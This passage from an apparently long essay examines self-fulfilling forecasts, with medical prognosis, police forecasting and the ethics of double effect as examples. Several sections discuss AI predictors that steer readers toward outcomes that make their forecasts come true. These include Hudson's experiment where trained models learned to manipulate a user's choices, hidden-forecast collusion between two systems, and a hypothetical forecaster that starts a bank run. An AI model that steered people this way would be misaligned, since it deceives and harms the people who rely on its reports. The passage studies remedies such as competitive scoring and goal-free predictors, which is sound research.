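The design also fails if hidden answers leak. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against responding to a hidden answer by asking a second system the same question, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes think that operators would be tempted to ask a second system or rephrase the question. They imagine two companies whose systems both forecast semiconductor prices. Each system predicts what will happen if its own forecast stays hidden but people read the other's. Each therefore adjusts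 to the other, and they can agree only on a self-fulfilling forecast. If every newspaper had a similar system, hiding one newspaper's forecast would make little difference.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's method leaves the forecasts public and cancels what the forecaster gains by influencing the outcome. It begins with conditional forecasts of what would happen under each action people might take. Boeken and colleagues show that if a forecast affects the outcome only through readers' actions, the correct forecast for each action doesn't depend on what the forecaster says.

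A single forecaster could still influence which action people take, as the false forecast of a jam on Route A did. Hudson imagines a type of intensive care patient of whom 90% die without extra care and 20% die with it. Under the quadratic rule, an accurate forecast of 90% scores 0.82 and one of 20% scores 0.68. The forecaster therefore scores higher by claiming that more than 90% would die even with extra care, so that the hospital withholds it.

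Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and subtract the average of the others' scores from each forecaster's own score. The hospital acts on the most favourable forecast it receives for each option. Suppose both forecasters falsely say that 95% would die with extra care. The hospital withholds the care, and because their scores are equal, each has a net score of 0. If one of them tells the truth instead, the hospital provides the care, and the honest forecaster's net score is 1.125 while the other's is -1.125. A forecaster gains nothing by moving patients to where their outcomes are easier to predict, because this raises both scores equally.

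Hudson proves that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and receives honest forecasts about it. Forecasts about actions not taken can still be somewhat wrong. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum rule can achieve the result, so Hudson thinks incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

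In a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models in a way that directly rewarded influence over a user's choices. Without competition, a model became very accurate about the actions the user took, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit levelled off. With competition, accuracy and benefit both kept rising. Hudson also took a model that had already learned to manipulate its user and had two slightly different versions of it compete. The manipulation declined faster than it did when Hudson simply stopped rewarding influence. Competition is a cleaner test than hiding forecasts because people still read and respond to the forecasts, and only the gain from influencing people is removed.

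The method depends on describing the actions in enough detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, the forecasters can still influence the diner's choice of dish. The method also depends on the forecasts being conditional, because competition between unconditional forecasts can give a forecaster a new reason to steer the outcome. Suppose two competing forecasters each publish an unconditional probability of a run, and depositors at the hypothetical bank respond to the average. If both publish 0.9, each nets 0. If one switches to 0, the average falls to 0.45 and the probability of a run falls to about 0.41. Because 0.41 is closer to 0 than to 0.9, the forecaster that switched nets about 0.13, even though its forecast is badly wrong.

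Boeken and colleagues propose another rule, which penalises a forecast according to an estimate of its distance from the probability it brings about. For example, the newspaper could publish the same forecast p about two similar but unconnected banks and record each result, y₁ and y₂, as 1 for a run and 0 for no run. The penalty would be (p − y₁)(p − y₂), which on average equals (p − f(p))². The average penalty is about 0.003 for a forecast of 1 and zero for each of the three correct forecasts. This rule removes the reward for exaggerating, but it doesn't favour 0.1 over 0.9.

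### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recognises that a problem remains, because even a purely predictive AI can in effect choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals. Bengio and colleagues develop the idea into a design for a predictor with no stake in the effects of its predictions. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this design with current frontier models, whose training rewards them for the later effects of their outputs. Bengio and colleagues give the example of training on human feedback, which rewards answers for their effect on raters.

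Their predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its published forecasts must not influence its training. The developers may not even choose between saved versions the way the newspaper's managers did, by checking which was more accurate after release. They may add later events to the data only to train a future version.

That exception could restart the cycle. The new data would include bank runs that earlier forecasts had helped to cause. If the data recorded only how often runs had happened, each new version of the predictor could move the forecast a little further from 0.7 towards 0.9. Bengio and colleagues reduce this risk by treating publication as an intervention. The predictor estimates what would happen if the newspaper published each possible forecast, so it has to learn the response function.

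The case for this design is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues state what the data preparation must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm. Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor to the product of how common such predictors are and how much training concentrates on them. They argue that both quantities are small but don't measure either. The argument also covers only harms that would take very large errors or many coordinated ones, so it doesn't cover a bank run, which a single, perfectly accurate forecast can start.

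When several forecasts would each come true if published, a separate program, not the predictor, chooses among them. It uses explicit rules that people can inspect, and it may favour the safer forecast. At the hypothetical bank, it could publish a forecast of 0.1 to keep depositors calm, and the people who wrote the rule would have chosen that means.

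## Whether it matters morally that the reactions are a means

Few people would object to a rule that publishes 0.1 to keep depositors calm, even though it relies on their reaction as much as a rule that publishes 0.9 and alarms them. So using people's reactions as a means can't be wrong in itself. Under the doctrine of double effect, it is objectionable only when someone is harmed, and even then the question of means may not decide the case. The doctrine requires a proportionately grave reason even for harm that is a side effect. The selective forecaster fails that condition whether or not it used its readers, because a correct forecast in a newspaper's archive is a very small good compared with the harm of a failed bank.

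The distinction matters more when accuracy is very valuable. Suppose a much larger crisis is coming, and people will heed the newspaper's warnings about it only if its record is unbroken. Starting a run at one small, sound bank would keep the record intact and save many livelihoods. In a second case, an editor truthfully reports that a bank gambled away its deposits, knowing that the report will make the bank fail. Even if the good and the harm are equally large in both cases, defenders of double effect will want to permit the report and forbid the forecast that starts the run.

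### Useful people and useless losses

The forecaster can say that it needed people to withdraw their money but didn't need anyone to lose any. Warren Quinn's *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) proposes a version of the doctrine that makes this defence irrelevant. Harmful agency is direct, in Quinn's terms, when the agent deliberately involves people in something to serve the agent's own purpose and they come to harm at least partly as a result. It is indirect when the agent has no such use for the victims, or has one that doesn't contribute to their harm. Agency can therefore be direct even if the harm itself isn't useful to the agent. A terror bomber who only wants civilians to look dead is still a direct agent, because he bombs them to serve his purpose and the bombing kills them.

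Fischer and colleagues describe a pair of Quinn's cases in which medical resources are scarce. In the first, doctors treat the patients they can cure most easily and leave the harder-to-cure patients untreated. In the second, doctors leave the harder-to-cure patients untreated to learn about the disease. The same patients go without treatment in both cases, but only the second group of doctors has a use for them. Quinn thinks that an agent who uses victims in this way offensively presumes that they are available for his purposes.

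The aware and selective forecasters involve depositors in a run because the run makes the forecast true, and the run costs some depositors their savings. Unless we treat the depositors as a single group, the forecasters' agency is direct only towards those who joined the run and still lost money. Those at the front of the queue help to make the forecast true but get their savings out, and a depositor who never saw the newspaper and stayed at home loses money without helping to make it true.

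Quinn also restricts direct agency to cases where the agent violates a right of the victim. Otherwise, as Fischer and colleagues point out, ordering soldiers into a justified battle would count as direct agency. It is not obvious which right a newspaper violates by printing a true sentence. The best candidate is the right not to be deceived, since readers don't know that the opposite forecast would have come true too. If the newspaper had told them this, the complaint would be much weaker.

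### Mary and the bomb

Fischer and colleagues think Quinn's distinction makes no moral difference. They imagine a bomb in a black box that threatens some valuable books in a library. In one version, we ask Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to fetch the box. The bomb kills her just after she carries it away from the books. In another, Mary is working at the far end of the library, and we put the box on her table and run. Our agency is direct in the first version, because we need Mary to carry the box, and indirect in the second, because we don't need her to do anything. Yet leaving a bomb beside her seems just as bad as sending her to fetch it, and she doesn't consent to the risk in either case.

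A newspaper could behave in the second way. Suppose a false rumour is about to ruin the bank where the newspaper keeps its money, and the newspaper diverts the panic by printing another bank's name. It doesn't need the second bank's depositors to achieve this, but it treats them no better than the selective forecaster treats its readers.

So a forecaster that exposes strangers to ruin for a trivial gain can't defend itself by showing that their losses were a side effect. The examples are weaker evidence that the distinction never matters. Saving some books could not nearly justify Mary's death in either version, which makes it hard to tell whether one version is worse. If the bomb threatened five people instead, moving it to Mary's table would resemble diverting the trolley, which most people think is permissible. Sending her to carry it away without telling her would still seem closer to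 pushing someone into the trolley's path.

Another version is a bigger problem for Quinn's wording. We send Mary with a steel case to protect the books, expecting the bomb to kill her while she is there. She forgets the case and carries the bomb away instead, which saves the books and kills her. What we planned for her never happened, so it didn't contribute to her death, and her mistake makes our agency indirect by Quinn's definition. Judging agents by their plans could avoid this result, but it would require rewriting the definition, which, as Fischer and colleagues note, depends partly on what actually contributes to the harm. A newspaper that set out to frighten its readers would be no less guilty if those readers ignored it and the bank failed because a broadcaster misread the headline.

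### Depositors who choose to run

A forecaster's most natural excuse is that nobody forced its readers to do anything. Quinn holds that when we can't use people without sacrificing something their rights protect, they should serve our goal "only voluntarily". Mary's agreement to fetch the box wasn't consent to carry a bomb. Similarly, depositors withdraw their money voluntarily, but they don't voluntarily serve the forecaster's goal, because they don't know that their withdrawals serve it.

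*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues that a group that fully understands what is going on can't deliberately enact a self-fulfilling prediction. If everyone knows that a prediction is only a means of producing the outcome, it no longer functions as a prediction. Someone who intends such a prediction to succeed therefore depends on other people's confusion. Bank runs are a difficult case for this argument, because a depositor who knows exactly why the newspaper predicted a run may still hurry to the bank, expecting other depositors to do the same. But that depositor would much rather nobody ran, so even with full knowledge they would not be willingly helping the newspaper cause a run.

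The forecaster may still be less to blame because readers choose how to react, much as an adviser is usually less to blame than someone who uses force. But the withdrawals are just as useful to the forecaster when readers choose to make them, and a plan that relies on people's decisions uses those people at least as much as one that relies on their bodies.

Deception can be a problem even when the outcome is good and there is no harm to object to. In 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described an experiment at an elementary school in which researchers gave teachers the names of about 20% of the pupils and said a test had shown that these children would soon make remarkable intellectual gains. In fact, the researchers had picked the names at random. Eight months later, the named children's IQ scores had risen significantly more than the other children's, apparently because the teachers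 treated them differently. The researchers relied on the teachers' reactions, but double effect gives no reason to object to helping children learn. A teacher could still complain about the lie, and a parent could ask why the other 80% had missed out.

### Success that hides mistakes

King and Mertens argue that people look for a mistake when a prediction fails, but have no reason to look when a prediction is self-fulfilling, because it comes true whatever mistakes went into it. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* calls these "errors without error signals". This fault doesn't depend on what the predictor intended or on whether the outcome was bad.

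In the paper's main example, three police captains receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high, but a software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. The first captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime than they otherwise would have, so the forecasts seem accurate. The second sends different officers to those places on different days without changing their numbers. She finds no unusual amount of crime and begins to question the forecasts. The third sends officers away from those places to spare them stress. They record little crime where a lot was predicted, and she too notices that something is wrong. Only the first captain continues to trust the forecasts, perhaps more than before. If the data scientists then feed her crime figures into their model, the error will carry over into the next forecasts.

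The unaware forecaster is in her position. It predicted a run because it had misread a sound bank's accounts, and because the run happened, nobody had a reason to reread them. It will probably misread the next bank's accounts too. The aware forecaster made no such mistake and can at least be asked to justify what it did. If the unaware forecaster is asked, it can sincerely reply that it was only predicting, and its readers can reply that they were only acting on a prediction. Although it used nobody as a means, it may be more dangerous to keep in the job than the aware forecaster.

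This argument explains much of what is troubling about self-fulfilling predictions, and it makes the question of means less important. But it can't explain everything, because a selective forecaster that published a full account of its method after the bank run would be hiding nothing and would still have ruined a sound bank. The remedies also differ, since controlled trials in which nobody acts on some of the predictions can expose hidden errors but don't make it acceptable to use people.

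### Hans

Medicine has the clearest examples of errors that nobody can find afterwards, such as a mistaken prognosis for a coma patient whose doctors then withdraw life support. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes a fictional patient of this kind, Hans, whose family agrees to the withdrawal after tests suggest that a cardiac arrest has severely damaged his brain.

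Hans's death goes into the records as a correct prediction whether or not the test was right. Suppose a test gives 100 patients a poor prognosis and is wrong about five of them. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, the records will show 100 correct predictions. Mistaken good prognoses are visible because doctors continue treating those patients and can see who fails to recover. New tests can repeat the hidden mistakes because researchers grade them against the same deaths.

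Hans's doctors acted to spare him a terrible life, not to be proved right. Mertens and colleagues think withdrawing treatment can be highly reasonable in such a case. Even if the prognosis was wrong, they regard the result as tragic but not necessarily objectionable, as long as the doctors acknowledge that their decision settled an uncertain outcome. By contrast, a doctor who pressed for withdrawal to protect a perfect record would be a plain case of direct agency.

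The obvious way to uncover hidden mistakes would be to keep such patients on life support and see what happens. But if the prognosis is credible, this would mean gaining information by prolonging a life the patient probably would not want, which is uncomfortably like Quinn's doctors withholding treatment to study a disease. In this case, avoiding the self-fulfilling prediction, rather than allowing it, could require using the patient as a means.

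A predictive model can also appear to improve while harming patients, without anyone intending the harm. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it starts reserving the therapy for the patients a model predicts will live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who would respond best.

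Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70% of the first group and 50% of the second survive for six months. Without it, only 30% of the second group do. A standard measure of such a model is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The new policy raises this measure from 0.60 to 0.70 by causing more of the patients with a poor prognosis to die.

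A fall in the measure would not show that a model was doing harm either, since successful treatment of high-risk patients would also lower it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in simple cases like this one, if a model's probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it, the model has changed no outcomes.

### What the evidence shows about poor prognoses

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often a real patient like Hans might have recovered. They studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation and were treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 1,431 died in circumstances that left their potential for recovery uncertain. Most of them died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and the rest died from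 organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four specialists from a panel of 38 reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if full treatment had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it was this high | All the experts thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
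| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The 63.8% figure includes any patient whom even one expert gave at least a 1% chance of recovery, so it doesn't mean that most of these patients would have recovered. The experts' typical estimate was below 1%. They also based their judgments on experience in hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment, so the self-fulfilling pattern may have influenced their expectations.

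Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, compared test results with actual outcomes in 101 patients at eight German hospitals. The patients were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest, and their doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. The tests recommended by medical guidelines did well when several agreed, as none of the 16 patients with at least two unfavourable results within 14 days had a good outcome. Larger studies in South Korea and Italy, in settings where doctors rarely or never withdraw treatment, also found no case in which such a combination wrongly predicted a poor outcome.

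This is good evidence that some poor prognoses are accurate for reasons other than withdrawal. But even if one in ten such patients could recover, a group of only 16 would have no recoveries about 19% of the time. Goetze and colleagues also could not hide the test results from the doctors, so the results may have influenced the doctors' later decisions.

The two studies are compatible because timing matters so much. Of the patients in the German study who did well, 18.2% had absent eye reflexes at the first measurement, which wrongly predicted a poor outcome, but only 3.0% had them at the last measurement within 14 days. In the American study, half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis happened within about 76 hours. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (2026) mentions patients with severe brain injuries who survived and recovered well after doctors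 had delayed withdrawal to arrange organ donation. Some patients who died after doctors withdrew treatment because of an early prognosis could therefore probably have recovered, but nobody knows how many.

### Whether a bad outcome distorts the judgement

The harm in these cases is so vivid that it may affect our judgement about what was a means. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a new programme solely to make money, knowing that it will also harm the environment but not caring about that. Of these people, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", only 23% said that he helped the environment intentionally, as Knobe reports in a later reply to critics. A second experiment in the 2003 paper, about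 a lieutenant whose order moves soldiers into or out of the enemy's line of fire, had similar results.

The finding has held up well. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (2026) put the chairman's story to 2,295 people in Germany, and 90.5% of respondents called the harm intentional, while only 7.5% said the same of the help. The asymmetry may not be universal, since *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Measuring the replicability of the Knobe effect") did not find it in an Iranian sample using a range of stories. Reflection also seems to weaken it. In *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti (2025) found that people who reasoned more deliberately, or took longer to answer, were less inclined to call a bad side effect intentional.

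Philosophers disagree about whether these answers reveal the ordinary concept of intentional action or just a wish to blame the chairman. Either way, people call the environmental damage intentional even though it isn't a means to the chairman's profits, which come from the programme and not from the damage. So a reader's feeling of certainty that the newspaper caused the bank run intentionally is poor evidence that the run was a means to accuracy.

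We can test this with a case where the outcome is good. Suppose calm depositors were easier to predict than frightened ones, and a forecaster that aimed only to be accurate chose "no run" for that reason. Its forecast calms the readers and saves a bank that would otherwise have failed. This forecaster relies on its readers' calm just as the selective forecaster relied on their fear. Many people would probably hesitate to say that it saved the bank intentionally, but whatever we conclude about whether the reactions are a means in one case must hold in the other.

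The example of the burglar who tries the doors along a street needs the same check, because our disapproval of burglary may influence what we say about his intentions. Suppose instead that a lost hiker tries the doors of several mountain huts and takes shelter in the first unlocked one. She would have been just as happy with any other hut, but she still intends to go into this one.
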